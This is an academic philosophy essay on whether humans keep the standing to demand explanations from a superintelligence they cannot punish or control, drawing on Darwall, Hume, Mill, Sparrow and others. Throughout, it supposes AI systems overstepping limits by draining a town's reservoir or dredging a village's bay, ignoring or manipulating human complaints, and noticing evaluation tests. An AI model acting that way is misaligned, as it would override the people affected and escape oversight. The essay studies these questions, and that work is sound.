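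We would notice that other things were missing only if something went wrong. If the foot-avoider fell over on a bus and landed on your toes, he would be dismayed at having broken his rule but see no reason to apologise to *you*. The superintelligence might likewise correct its mistakes as an engineer strengthens a bridge, without explaining itself to the people they affected. If it never made a mistake, nobody would find this out, but people would still have reason to care about it, just as an employee whose wages have always arrived on time has reason to care whether she has a contract.

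Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes a related case about decisions that courts and hospitals might hand over to AI. She argues that someone facing life in prison deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what the sentence means for that particular life. Leaving the decision to an AI system would, in her view, deny the prisoner recognition respect even if every human expert agreed with the result. She and Darwall both allow that correct treatment can be disrespectful, but for different reasons. Susienka wants somebody to bear the moral weight of the decision, which she connects with the vulnerability humans share. By Darwall's standard, a superintelligence that understood a life sentence better than any judge ever has would still fail to respect the prisoner if it denied that he was entitled to ask it for reasons.

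### Recognising a demand as a reason

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give three conditions for holding an agent responsible, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) applies their account to AI. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge which option is better, and be able to act on that judgement. The foot-avoider meets all three, and so would a superintelligence that worked out the best policy and carried it out. Darwall's test is more specific, because the agent must be able to treat *someone's demand* as a reason.

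Suppose a fishing village tells a superintelligence to stop dredging its bay. A mind that couldn't recognise this as a demand might still infer that the villagers are angry, that they may sabotage the dredger, or that the fish are worth more to them than it had estimated. Any of these could be a good reason to stop, but most of that reason would disappear if it found an easier way to calm the villagers. A mind that recognised the demand would also see that the villagers have a say over the bay, and that it would owe them an explanation if it carried on.

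Darwall distinguishes being reasonable from being rational. Rational agents choose effective means to their ends and act well on reasons in general. Reasonable agents give due weight to other people's legitimate demands. A superior mind would presumably be very rational, but it might not be reasonable at all.

The usual example of someone clever but unreasonable is the psychopath. Real people with psychopathy vary, and philosophers tend to discuss a simplified figure. He knows what other people want, predicts how they will react and can recite the moral rules, but he is unmoved by the thought that anyone has a claim on him. He is like a colour-blind driver who has memorised that the top light means stop and would be lost if somebody rearranged the lights.

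Hunt (2023), in *It Cannot Be Fitting to Blame God*, includes people with psychopathy among those it is unfitting to blame, because blame doesn't motivate them and they can't feel its sting. Darwall quotes Adam Smith's remark that resentment aims less at causing pain than at making the offender "sensible" that the victim did not deserve such treatment. It is hard to see the point of resentment when the offender can't recognize this. Some philosophers do blame psychopaths, because psychopaths know they are hurting people and choose to do it anyway. If these philosophers are right, people could condemn a superior mind like this, but they still couldn't make a demand that it was able to accept.

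The villagers would still have some claims if the dredging mind could not recognize their demands. They could complain to whoever had built the mind and put it to work in their bay. They could also try to restrain it, as they would a dangerous animal. But they would be mistaken to expect it to answer for what it had done.

Claiming not to see why the villagers' objections should matter would also be a convenient excuse for a superior mind. If it can predict exactly when the villagers will feel wronged, and which of their complaints other people will find fair, it seems to have most of what it needs to understand them, so people would be right to be suspicious. But the claim might be true, because knowing how demands affect people is different from being able to treat a demand as a reason.

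### Could an artificial mind meet the condition?

According to *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025), most people who have considered the question have concluded that machines can't be moral agents. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) agree about present-day systems, but they think it is a distraction to attribute this to how hard the systems are to understand and control. Humans often don't know why they acted as they did either, and make up reasons when asked. They can still be responsible because responsibility is a skill rather than a fixed trait, and other people's indignation helps them maintain it.

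Vallor and Vierkant argue that holding someone accountable works only if they are vulnerable to blame. A doctor who misses a diagnosis risks her confidence, reputation and career. A diagnostic program has nothing to lose, and usually so many people share the work of building and running it that none of them faces what the doctor faces. This is a plausible account of how humans learn to be responsible, but it is less clear that an agent who had learned in some other way would have to remain vulnerable. Someone who had become too serene to feel shame could still see that he owed you an apology.

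Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI without feelings could in principle meet a similar condition. They start from John Rawls's requirement that citizens be able to act *from* principles of justice, and not merely in accordance with them. Rawls wanted to exclude people who cooperate only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take the requirement to be that an agent's commitment would survive a change in its circumstances, and they think training might produce such a commitment. Researchers could test for it by simulating a democracy in which the AI belongs first to the majority and then to a minority, though a sophisticated system might notice the test. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think today's systems can act from principles in this way. They also point out that, according to Kant, people can't be certain of their own motives.

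The foot-avoider would pass their test. He keeps off people's feet whether he is in the majority or the minority, and whether or not treading on them would benefit him. The test can distinguish a principled agent from an opportunist, but it can't show whether the principled agent accepts that anyone may hold it to its principles. A different experiment might come closer to showing this. The dredging could do the same damage to the bay in every simulation, while the villagers agreed to it in some and objected in others, and in some a rival dredging company objected instead. The AI wouldn't need to feel anything to respond to these differences, and if it did respond to them even when nobody could make trouble for it, that would be some evidence that it was treating people's demands as reasons.

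Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no evidence about behaviour could be enough to show that an AI system has undertaken a commitment. To undertake a commitment is to occupy a position in a practice in which others can challenge and sanction you, and no ability, however great, amounts to such a position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems one. He is right that ability alone doesn't create obligations. But he ties obligation too closely to what other people can do, since a dictator whom nobody can challenge or sanction still owes his victims an answer.

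### A being with rights and no duties

Philosophers were debating whether God owes humans anything long before they asked the same about a superintelligence. That debate is useful here because it raises the question of what would exempt him. It might be that he is perfect, that he created everything, or simply that he is so far above everyone else. Only the last of these would certainly be true of a superintelligence.

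In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant sorts the beings with whom people might have legal relations. Animals have neither rights nor duties, and other human beings have both. Serfs and slaves, as he describes them, would have duties but no rights. God would have rights but no duties, though Kant adds that philosophy alone can't show that anything belongs in this class, because God is not an object of possible experience.

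In the *Groundwork* (1785), Kant had given reasons for thinking of God in this way. He argued that "ought" does not apply to a holy will, because such a will already necessarily wills what is right. He also described a "kingdom of ends", an ideal community of rational beings under common laws. Its head is not subject to anyone else's will, and only a being with no needs and unlimited power could hold that position.

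Both reasons rest on God's perfection. A superintelligence might behave very well, but its intelligence wouldn't make wrongdoing impossible. It would also have needs, such as electricity. In Kant's terms, it would therefore be a member of the kingdom of ends, not its head, and would have duties like any other member.

The philosopher Mark Murphy defends a more recent exemption in *God's Own Ethics* (2017), which Satta quotes at length in *Is There a Duty-Generating Special Relationship of Creator to Creature?* Murphy writes about the "Anselmian being", the absolutely perfect being theologians have discussed since Anselm in the eleventh century. He accepts that such a being has decisive reasons never to intend evil to its creatures, but denies that it is required to promote their good. In his view, the morality that treats harm to people as something to prevent is a human morality, which does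 not necessarily bind a perfect being. He also denies that creatures have intrinsic value, meaning value that does not depend on their relations to other beings.

Satta traces these conclusions to Murphy's ideas about God's greatness and sovereignty. A superintelligence could not appeal to those ideas, because it would be greater than human beings but not the greatest possible being. But Murphy also remarks that the relationship between God and his creatures is not one of equals. If inequality were enough to cancel an obligation, a superintelligence could say the same about its relationship with humans.

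In *Divine authority as divine parenthood*, Hadsell describes several other reasons for denying that God has duties. Some classical theists, who hold that God is simple and unchanging, say that he is not a moral agent. Others think that having duties would be incompatible with one of his perfections. And some who believe that moral obligations come from God's commands argue that he could have obligations only if there were an authority above him, or if he could command himself.

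The last argument depends on God's supremacy, not his goodness, so it looks more useful to a superintelligence, which could likewise point out that no human is above it. But anyone who thinks that obligations come from God's commands believes there is an authority above every creature, and that would include the superintelligence. A divine command theorist therefore has no more reason to exempt it from obligations than to exempt an emperor.

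### What a creator owes

Murphy argues that creating something is merely causal. God doesn't make a promise to his creatures by creating them, or join a practice with its own rules. Murphy compares him to an artist, who doesn't have to respond to her own painting in any way beyond what its value would require of everyone. Satta replies that this is a poor comparison because paintings can't suffer or reason. Murphy also says that parents and children are equals in their humanity. Satta responds that even if they are, it isn't clear that this is why parents have duties to their children.

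To show that equality isn't necessary, Satta asks you to imagine that you run the Game. You choose contestants who have never heard of it and have not agreed to take part, and they must live for several years in an enclosed world you control. The standard settings include many hardships, some pointless, which you could remove with almost no effort. You are paid the same whatever you do. Satta thinks you owe the contestants at least enough good things to make those years worth living through.

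Satta then imagines otherwise the same case, except that you are an immortal non-human being of great but limited power who has never met a human or been to Earth. Your obligations seem unchanged. He concludes that someone who voluntarily puts others in wholly new circumstances without their consent has an obligation to promote their welfare if he can do so with virtually no sacrifice. In a further version, genetic engineers produce the contestants from a catalogue, which makes the case more like creation, and Satta thinks the obligation remains.

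His argument rests on creation only because creation is one way of putting someone in circumstances they did not choose. A superintelligence would not have created human beings, but it might put them in such circumstances by rebuilding the world's economy within a few years. The immortal Game Master is also a better model for a superintelligence than God is, because he is powerful without being perfect.

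Satta's principle is deliberately weak. It requires only that people's lives be worth living on balance, allowing for their own bad choices, and the obligation might lapse if helping were too great a burden. (In one version, you are in agony whenever you help a contestant.) But the duty is *owed to* the people it benefits. Satta says they can release the Game Master from it if they understand what they are giving up. In this they are like the father who lets his daughter stand on his feet, and unlike the people whose feet the foot-avoider spares.

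When you imagine being the immortal Game Master, you give him your own conscience, which limits what the example can show. It shows that power and a different nature don't cancel an obligation in somebody capable of having one, but not that a Game Master with the mind of a psychopath would have any obligation to the contestants, or that he could recognise it if he did.

Satta also considers the objection that if God owed his creatures anything, they would be limiting his sovereignty. He answers that God would have limited himself by choosing to create them, just as he would by making a promise. This answer doesn't depend on the rest of the argument. If a superintelligence promised the village that it would leave the bay alone, the villagers would have a claim against it, and its much greater intelligence would not release it from the promise.

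Hadsell goes further than Satta and argues that God is literally a kind of parent. He starts from a passage in Kant, who held that parents bring a child into the world "without his consent and on our own initiative" and are therefore obliged to make the child as content with its condition as they can. Hadsell thinks God, as a cause of everyone's existence, also has parental duties and must have authority over people to carry them out.

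For believers who can't accept that God owes people anything, Hadsell suggests that God might have a duty *to himself* to act in keeping with his loving character. Abandoning a vulnerable person he had created would be cruel, so he would have to take care of that person, but he would owe this only to himself. This makes God an extremely benevolent foot-avoider. Some believers may be content with that because they trust his character, but humans would have no such assurance about a superintelligence that answered only to itself.

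Arguments from creation apply to a superintelligence in reverse, because humans would be its creators. If Hadsell and Satta are right, its makers might owe it something, provided it was sentient or rational. They might also have some authority over it, but a parent's authority is limited to what the child's care requires, and a superintelligence might not need care for long. The end of that authority would not release it from its other obligations. An adult daughter who takes her father's car without asking owes him an explanation, even though he no longer has parental authority over her.

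### Blaming a God one worships

Someone could accept that God has obligations and still think it wrong to blame him. Hunt's argument for this view starts with Finn, who accuses his neighbour Winnow of stealing his mail. A week later she promises never to do it again. In one version of the case, she has realised that stealing mail is wrong and would now be ashamed to do it, while in the other she has realised that she might get caught. Finn's mail is equally safe in both versions, but only the first gives him reason to stop blaming her, or at least to blame her much less. Hunt concludes that the aim of blame is to change the ethical character of the person it addresses.

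Almost all theists believe that God's character can't change. Hunt argues that blaming God therefore can't be fitting, because it would aim at an impossible change. If nobody could ever fittingly blame God, then God can't be blameworthy. Hunt thinks that someone who can't be blameworthy can't do wrong, so he concludes that God can't do wrong.

Hunt's argument depends on God's being unchangeable, which philosophers since Plato have often inferred from his perfection. It does not depend on God's power, intelligence or goodness. If Hunt is right, an evil spirit with an equally unchangeable character could not do wrong either, which is hard to believe. Blame may have other aims that Hunt overlooks, such as getting someone to admit what they did.

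In any case, the argument would not exempt a superintelligence from blame, because its character could change. Hunt imagines a brother so deeply dishonest that he will never reform. Hunt thinks it is still fitting to blame him, though it may be useless, because he could in principle become honest. The same would be true of a superintelligence that guarded its goals so well that nobody ever managed to alter them.

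Hunt also insists that the change must happen in the right way. If a surgeon removed the part of Winnow's brain that allowed her to steal, Finn's blame would not have achieved its aim. Likewise, if engineers responded to the villagers' complaints by rewriting the dredging mind's values, the bay might be safer, but the mind itself would not have answered those complaints.

Many people get angry with God. In one study Hunt cites, 62 per cent of people said that they sometimes did. In another, both atheists and believers sometimes found it difficult to forgive him. The Bible does not clearly condemn people for this anger. The speaker of Psalm 22 begins by asking "my God" why he has forsaken him. In Genesis, Abraham pleads for Sodom by asking whether the judge of all the earth will not do what is right. Job accuses God of treating him unjustly, and his friends defend God. At the end of the book,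 God is angry with the friends and says that Job has spoken rightly.

A defender of such protests can say that they aim to change what God does, not to improve his character. Abraham appeals to God's justice because he believes in it, and he asks God to act differently toward one city. Hunt's premises leave room for this, since many theists who think God's character is fixed also think he can change what he feels and does in response to people. Protest might even be a form of worship, because appealing to God's justice would be pointless for someone who thought him unjust. Hunt could reply that this is pleading, not blame, because anyone who is certain that God is good must also suspect that God has reasons they don't know about.

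The defence relies on the worshipper's trust in God and on what God has promised or shown himself to be. God is not answerable simply because he is the creator or superior. Only part of the defence would apply to a superintelligence. If it had made promises or announced the principles it followed, people could hold it to them as Abraham holds God to justice. But they would have no general reason to assume that it was good. Job's friends thought that Job must be at fault because God could not be, and the same argument would be much worse if made on behalf of a superintelligence.

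### Accusers who are also makers

In the religious debate, people accuse the being that made them, whereas with a superintelligence they would be accusing a being they had made. It could reply that its makers are to blame for any faults it has, just as people have often blamed God for theirs.

Whether being made by others excuses a superior mind depends on what its makers did. If they gave it bad values that it can examine and change, it is in much the same position as an adult who had a bad upbringing. That might reduce its blame, but it would still have to answer for what it does. If they made it unable to recognise anyone's demands, it does have an excuse. But the excuse is that inability, and it would be just as good if the mind had come about by accident.

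Making the mind could also weaken its makers' right to complain. A father who taught his son to steal is badly placed to blame him for stealing, but a shopkeeper the son robbed can still blame him. Most people would be in the shopkeeper's position, since only a few would have designed the superintelligence and most of the others would have had no say in it. The villagers could therefore hold it to account for ruining their bay, and its makers too.

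## Demands without the power to punish

The villagers might have no way to punish the dredging mind if it ignored their complaint. On one old view, they would then have had no complaint of justice, because justice exists only between parties who can hurt one another.

### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among human beings, so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment", however badly we provoked them. Hume thought that the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could have no rights or property. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted and could keep the rest only as long as we let them.

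The example belongs to a series in which Hume changes some feature of human life and asks whether justice would survive. Nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours if nature gave everyone more than they could want, or if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. After a shipwreck, people may grab anything that floats, whoever owns it. In each case the rules of justice have stopped being useful, and Hume concludes that their usefulness was the only reason for having them. The weak creatures are another such case, because the strong lose nothing by robbing them and a rule against it would be useless.

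Hume thought that animals were plainly in this position. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to think the same of Native Americans, and had treated them without justice or even humanity. Hume did not suggest that human beings might be the weak species, but the political philosopher Brian Barry observed that we would fit Hume's description if we met a species with far more advanced technology (discussed in Zagorac 2015, *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*).

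Suppose a superintelligence takes a town's reservoir to cool its machines. A follower of Hume could argue that rules of justice bind an agent only where following them is useful, and that following them toward people is useful only if those people can make trouble for anyone who breaks the rules. The townspeople can't make trouble for the superintelligence. On this argument, it owes them no justice, and if standing is the authority to demand what one is owed, they have no standing.

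Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, point out that states keep the peace partly because each fears the damage the others could do. Such deterrence requires roughly comparable power, and it is not clear that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself.

Hume's argument is weaker where it appeals to usefulness. A rule against taking reservoirs would be very useful to the town. When Hume says that no inconvenience results from power over the weak, he can only mean that the powerful suffer none. Yet he also says that justice owes its existence to its *public* utility. His conclusion follows only if the public excludes the weak creatures, and his only reason for excluding them is that they are weak.

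Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, notices that Hume describes the creatures' position in surprisingly social terms. They obey commands, hold possessions and give them up, and are rational enough to resent all this. Hume seems to assume that the rules can't protect them because they had no part in making the rules, but the law can give rights to children, who have no part in making it either. Baier suggests a more charitable reading, on which the weak can't depend on the conventions of the strong to protect them. She thinks Hume mainly had women in mind. In an earlier book he had described how the "voluntary conventions of men" imposed duties of chastity on women, and he could naturally have wondered whether women were parties to those conventions.

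Baier reads Hume's example as a warning about what the strong are likely to do. A superior mind might well make rules that bind people without protecting them. But such rules would not show that people had no rights, just as similar rules did not show that women had none.

If Hume were right, people would still have the laws of humanity to rely on. Zagorac explains that humanity, for Hume, is a disinterested preference for the well-being of others, which works through sympathy and is part of human nature. She doesn't think it protects the weak well enough even from other human beings, because we feel it for many more people than we help. We can be sorry for people on the other side of the world and do nothing for them. A superior mind might have no sympathy at all. Even if it had plenty, the townspeople could only call it cruel for taking their reservoir, not demand the water back.

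### The difference between an injury and no favour

Hume admits that his weak creatures feel resentment. Thomas Reid's argument about favours and injuries suggests that this concedes too much, although Reid was not discussing the creatures. According to Powell and Yaffe, in *Reid on Favors, Injuries, and the Natural Virtue of Justice*, Reid was arguing against Hume's earlier claim that justice is an "artificial" virtue, one that nobody would admire without certain social conventions.

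Reid argued that anybody who can tell a favour from an injury must already have the idea of being owed something, which is the idea of justice. Hume accepted that gratitude and resentment are natural and don't depend on conventions, so Reid concluded that the idea of justice can't depend on conventions either.

The superintelligence withholds a favour if it declines to build the town a second reservoir, but it injures the townspeople if it drains the one they have. They can tell the difference without working out whether they could retaliate. Likewise, a mugger injures a frail pensioner in the same way as he injures a weightlifter, although attacking the weightlifter is riskier for him.

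Powell and Yaffe describe two ways Hume might answer Reid's argument. He could deny that resentment includes any thought about what one is owed. A dog growls when you take its bone, though it presumably has no concept of property. Or he could say that people can think of some treatment as undeserved without having any idea of what it would be to deserve it. Reid would find this absurd, since he held that nobody can conceive of one side of a contradiction without conceiving of the other. Powell and Yaffe conclude that Reid's argument works only if we accept a view of the mind that Hume rejected. But the first reply doesn't fit the weak creatures well, because Hume says they are rational. If they don't think anybody has wronged them, it is hard to see why he calls their feeling resentment and not just anger.

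The argument has a larger gap. People can resent things that do them no injustice, such as losing a fair game of chess, so the creatures might have the idea of injustice and misapply it. In *Morals*, Reid separately claims that mature people can see that justice is obligatory without thinking about its usefulness. He appeals to the indignation everyone feels at an atrocity, before any cool reflection on the good of society, and to the pangs of guilt that robbers and pirates have confessed.

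Adam Smith, a friend of Hume's, had a similar complaint. Pack and Schliesser (2006), in *Smith's Humean Criticism of Hume's Account of the Origin of Justice*, explain that Smith thought Hume had paid too little attention to resentment and too much to utility. Even stupid and thoughtless people hate fraud and enjoy seeing it punished, but few of them have ever considered whether society could exist without justice. Smith thought the usefulness of justice might strengthen this feeling but didn't usually produce it.

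Reid and Smith are convincing about how human beings think. But a superior mind could accept all this and reply that human resentment is a habit left over from living among rough equals, with no bearing on what it owes them. To answer this, we can test Hume's view on a case involving only human beings. Suppose a man has kidnapped a woman and is holding her on an island where no one will ever look. She can't make him feel the effects of her resentment, yet it would be extraordinary to say that he owed her kindness but not her freedom. Hume could answer that rules of justice are useful only if they are general, so the kidnapper can't exempt himself just because his victim is helpless. This is a good answer, but if a general rule can protect someone who has no power of her own, Hume needs a further reason to limit it to one species.

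Darwall uses Reid's distinction to explain tort law, which covers wrongs for which one person can sue another. The victim of an injury has a special claim to compensation and can waive it. But under the rule of law, victims may not collect it themselves. A widow who wins her case against a mining company can't seize its trucks, because only the court has the power to enforce her claim.

### Sanctions and threats

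The court's power raises the question of what force adds to a demand. Darwall's sergeant and the soldier with the keys could each lock the private in the same cell for the same weekend, but only the sergeant would be holding him responsible.

Hart's distinction between obliging people and obligating them is easiest to see when the force disappears. If you notice that the gunman's gun is a toy, you are no longer obliged to hand over your wallet. If the tax inspectors go on strike, you may be more tempted not to pay your taxes, and you may get away with it, but you are still obligated to pay them.

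Darwall adds, following Joseph Raz, that even justified coercion is different from a sanction. If a man is about to push somebody off a station platform, a bystander may be right to stop him by threatening to hit him, and needn't claim any authority to punish him. A sanction that holds someone responsible needs a justification that this person could reasonably be expected to accept. It isn't enough that the penalty would deter others or that the wrongdoer's suffering would be fitting. It might be fitting for a cruel man to be lonely without anyone having the authority to lock him up alone.

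People could lose this kind of sanction while they still had the power to impose penalties. A driver who parks in an ambulance bay and pays the fine as if it were a parking charge has lost some money, but he hasn't accepted that he did anything wrong. A superior mind might treat every human penalty this way, weighing it against the value of the water and carrying on whenever the water was worth more. The town would then have influenced its behaviour without getting it to answer for what it did.

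Suppose the town could cut off the superintelligence's electricity. It might do this in self-defence, to stop the mind from draining the reservoir. It might threaten to do it to get something it had no right to, such as control of a neighbouring town's water. Or it might do it as a penalty for taking the reservoir, after hearing the mind's excuse and finding it inadequate. The town would be using the same power in all three cases, but it would be exercising its standing only in the last.

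If the switch stopped working, the town would lose all of these options. It could still demand an explanation and accept or reject the answer, because its authority to do so never came from the switch. This authority is separate from the power to punish, which a gang can have without any authority to make demands.

### What may be exacted

Darwall cites with approval Mill's remark that a duty may be exacted like a debt, which might seem to tie demands back to the power to punish. In the same passage, Mill says that we don't call an act wrong unless we mean that the person "ought to be punished in some way or other" for it. If the law doesn't punish them, other people's opinion should, and failing that, their own conscience.

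Mill says that a person may *rightfully* be compelled to do his duty, which concerns what others are permitted to do, not what they are able to do. A mind could therefore still have duties even if nobody could exact anything from it, just as a man who borrows money and disappears to a country where his creditors can't reach him still owes it. But a permission that nobody can use may not be worth much, so it matters whether any of Mill's three sanctions could affect a superior mind.

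The law could reach a superior mind only if the mind cooperated. Such cooperation is conceivable, since people sometimes pay fines that nobody would have collected. A superior mind that paid compensation to the town because a court had found against it would be treating the court as having authority over it, but it would still be deciding each time whether to submit. The payment would also hardly be a penalty if the mind could earn the money back within hours.

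Public opinion can hurt a restaurant owner by driving away her customers and by making her ashamed. A superior mind might not need anyone's business, and it could be shamed only if it cared what human beings thought and believed their judgement was worth something. It might think they had misunderstood what it was doing, and it might be right. If it was also very persuasive, it could change their opinion without changing its conduct.

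Conscience is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on other people's power. An agent with a conscience can reproach itself however powerful it is. Greater ability might even make its conscience harder to escape, since a mind with a perfect memory couldn't forget what it had done. But other people don't impose this penalty, and nobody can count on the agent to impose it on itself.

It also matters what the conscience is about. Mill might count the foot-avoider's dismay at breaking his rule as a punishment, but it isn't guilt in Darwall's sense, because the man doesn't accept that anyone else has the standing to blame him. A superior mind that could feel guilt would refill the reservoir and acknowledge that it had owed the town the water, while one with the foot-avoider's conscience might refill it just as promptly but see no reason to tell anyone.

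So Mill's account leaves room for a superior mind to have duties that people can't enforce. But the only sanction likely to reach such a mind is its own conscience, and people would have to depend on that conscience without being able to create or strengthen it from outside.

### Accountability without consequences

Scholars of government have disagreed about whether accountability includes sanctions by definition. They are usually writing about officials and institutions, and are more interested in practical arrangements than in moral status.

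In "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens influentially defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as the embarrassment of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and they don't have to happen every time. But Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely handing over information.

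On this definition, a superior mind that could never suffer consequences would not be accountable to people, even if it scrupulously answered all their questions. This contradicts Darwall less than it seems to, because Bovens's definition still includes an obligation to explain, and nothing in it implies that the obligation disappears when the consequences do. If a parliament loses the power to dismiss a minister, the minister may stop being accountable in Bovens's sense and still owe the parliament an explanation, in which case the parliament keeps its standing.

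In "Delimiting Democratic Accountability" (2009), the British political theorist Mark Philp defines accountability without reference to sanctions. On his account, someone is accountable for a matter if some person or body can require them to report on their conduct and explain or justify it. Whether anyone can punish them is a separate question, and the power to punish may belong to a different body.

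Philp's definition fits many real institutions. The British Parliamentary Ombudsman investigates complaints against government departments and can't fine them or order them to pay. But she can require them to produce documents, and a court can deal with anybody who obstructs her. Her demands for answers therefore have some force behind them, even though she can't punish the conduct people complained about. People would have no such force behind their demands on a superior mind. It would still be accountable to them if "can require" means having the authority to demand an answer, but not if it means being able to get one. Philp shows that answering doesn't have to lead to punishment, but not that anybody will answer without some kind of pressure.

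In "A Contingency Theory of Accountability" (2014), the American political scientist Jane Mansbridge contrasts accountability based on sanctions with accountability based on trust. If you suspect that your agent doesn't share your aims, you have to watch him and penalise him when he fails you. But sometimes you can find an agent who already wants to do what you want, for reasons of his own. It then makes sense to put your effort into choosing well and to watch him less. Accountability will then mostly consist of his explaining himself to you and talking things over. Too much monitoring may do harm, if an honest person who is treated as a suspect stops caring about the job.

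This is the most promising model of how a superior mind could be accountable to people who can't punish it. It would answer them because it wanted to, and it would regard answering as something it owed them. But the model depends on choosing a trustworthy agent. Voters who choose badly can normally choose again, whereas people might have only one chance to choose a superior mind before it became too powerful to replace. Most of them would probably have no part in the choice, and those who did would have to judge how it would behave later from how it behaved while it was weaker. Even with help from outside evaluators, they would be taking a very large risk.

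Trust also differs from accountability. You might trust a lifeboat completely without supposing that it owes you an explanation. Mansbridge's theory is not one of mere reliance, because her agents still have to give an account of themselves.

### Rights in name only

Some philosophers would object that if a superior mind can take the reservoir whenever it likes, and nobody can stop it or punish it, the town has no meaningful right to the water.

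Susan James defends a view of this kind in "Rights as Enforceable Claims" (2003). She argues that to have a right, a person must be able to claim it and have the claim enforced. A government that announces a right to housing but provides no houses and no court to complain to hasn't yet given anybody that right. Raymond Geuss is harsher in *History and Illusion in Politics* (2001). He thinks a right requires some mechanism for enforcing it, and that talk of human rights where no such mechanism exists is a kind of magical thinking.

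A serious practical worry is that people who are told they have a right may stop asking for the police, money and courts that would protect them. A superior mind could benefit from assuring everyone that their rights are intact while it does as it pleases.

But if enforcement is part of having a right, it is hard to explain what is wrong when enforcement fails. Suppose a landowner bribes every judge in a province not to hear his tenants' cases. The natural complaint is that he has prevented the tenants from enforcing their rights. If James is right, the landowner has abolished the rights themselves, and could then take the tenants' cattle without violating any right of theirs. James could reply that the tenants still *ought* to have rights and that the landowner wrongs them by making this impossible. But then they have a claim against him that doesn't depend on enforcement, which is all that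 standing requires.

This reply concedes that the town's legal right to its reservoir might disappear if a superior mind took over the courts and everyone stopped treating the old law as law. Darwall himself accepts that a legal system can't exist unless some people, perhaps only the officials, treat it as having authority. The town would still have a moral claim, but a person who needs water has good reason to want more than that. Whether there is any point in pressing such a claim without hope of success is a separate question.

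Onora O'Neill has a different test, which people sometimes confuse with enforceability. In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), she argues that a right must be claimable, meaning that we can say who has the corresponding duty. If someone steals your coat, you know whom to complain to, whether or not you can get it back. But if everybody has a right to food and nobody in particular has the duty to provide it, a hungry person has no one to claim it from until institutions assign that duty.

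Human claims against a superior mind would often pass O'Neill's test more easily than claims against human institutions do. If one superintelligence drained a town's reservoir, the town would know whom to address. Knowing whom to address would be harder if a thousand systems had each contributed slightly to a drought, or if people wanted help that no particular system had a duty to give. The test therefore supports claims against being harmed more firmly than claims to a share of whatever a superior mind could provide. Under the test, neither kind of claim depends on the power to punish.

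### A kind master

Republicans, in the political philosopher's sense, would be less interested in whether people keep their rights than in whether they are free. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, begins with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we were lucky, the computers might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence want to make sure that it will be friendly. Sparrow argues that they overlook what is wrong with being a pet, which is that even a well-treated one is subject to its owner's will.

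Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, takes his account of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit. According to Pettit, someone dominates you to the extent that they can arbitrarily interfere in your choices, meaning that nothing forces them to take account of your interests as you see them. They dominate you even if they never interfere. Luck repeats Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the bridle at any moment.

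Sparrow considers several ways a friendly superintelligence might avoid dominating people, such as asking them what they want and listening to their discussions. But he thinks legitimate power has to be "hostage to reason", which involves more than listening. A government that fails to convince its citizens has to face some check on what it does, and as a last resort they can overthrow it. People could not do this to a superintelligence, and a guarantee that it would never *want* to harm them would not help, because it could still harm them if it wanted to.

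Sparrow says humans would remain free under a superintelligence that was incapable of acting against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that such a system would be a genuine agent, or that anybody could build it. And if its fixed idea of human interests were mistaken, people couldn't correct it. Luck isn't persuaded by the doubt about agency. You are probably unable to form a desire to torture a child for fun, and this doesn't stop you from being an agent.

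Luck's main objection is that the same argument would give us a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. God could interfere in anybody's choices, nobody could overthrow him, and few people would expect to look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone who hopes that God exists must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be as free as possible. He imagines a future in which humanity has become decadent and fearful, and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one version, a friendly superintelligence can't act against human wishes, so the massacre goes ahead. In the other, the superintelligence prevents the massacre, and this future is better even though humanity is less free in it.

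Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that children couldn't be brought up with proper care and intimacy if parents had no power to dominate them. Gheaus thinks parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but that some domination does more good than harm. Luck uses her argument only to show that domination can sometimes be acceptable. He doesn't claim that adults are like children in this respect, and he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right sort of agent to dominate people.

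Luck is right that it can be good for somebody to be able to stop us. But the police can stop people from committing murder without dominating them, provided that citizens can challenge what the police do. His example needs a power that no human can challenge, but only because he has made the whole of humanity guilty. It doesn't show that people should accept such a power in ordinary matters like the control of a reservoir. Even if the superintelligence was right to prevent the massacre, people could still be entitled to ask it afterwards why it had thought this necessary.

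A better reply to Sparrow on the question of standing accepts nearly everything he says, but holds that people can have standing without being free. A master dominates his slaves as completely as anyone can dominate another person, but they still have claims against him, including a claim to be released. Republicans need this to be true if they want to say that he wrongs the slaves by keeping them. Equal power, meanwhile, doesn't guarantee respect. Two neighbours who each own a rifle may look one another in the eye and leave each other's fences alone without either thinking the other has any authority.

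This reply concedes a great deal. If Sparrow is right about superintelligence, people who kept their standing would still live at its mercy, and a friendly character would only make this more comfortable. Living at its mercy might also change how they behaved. Sparrow expects that they would pander to the superintelligence, as pets try to please their owners, for fear of what it might do if it lost patience with them. Adam Smith noticed that people defer even without fear. They defer to kings mostly because they admire their position, and can hardly bring themselves to oppose a king when the good of society requires it. A town that feared and admired a superior mind might stop asking for its water back while it still had the authority to ask.

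## Answers that humans cannot check or follow

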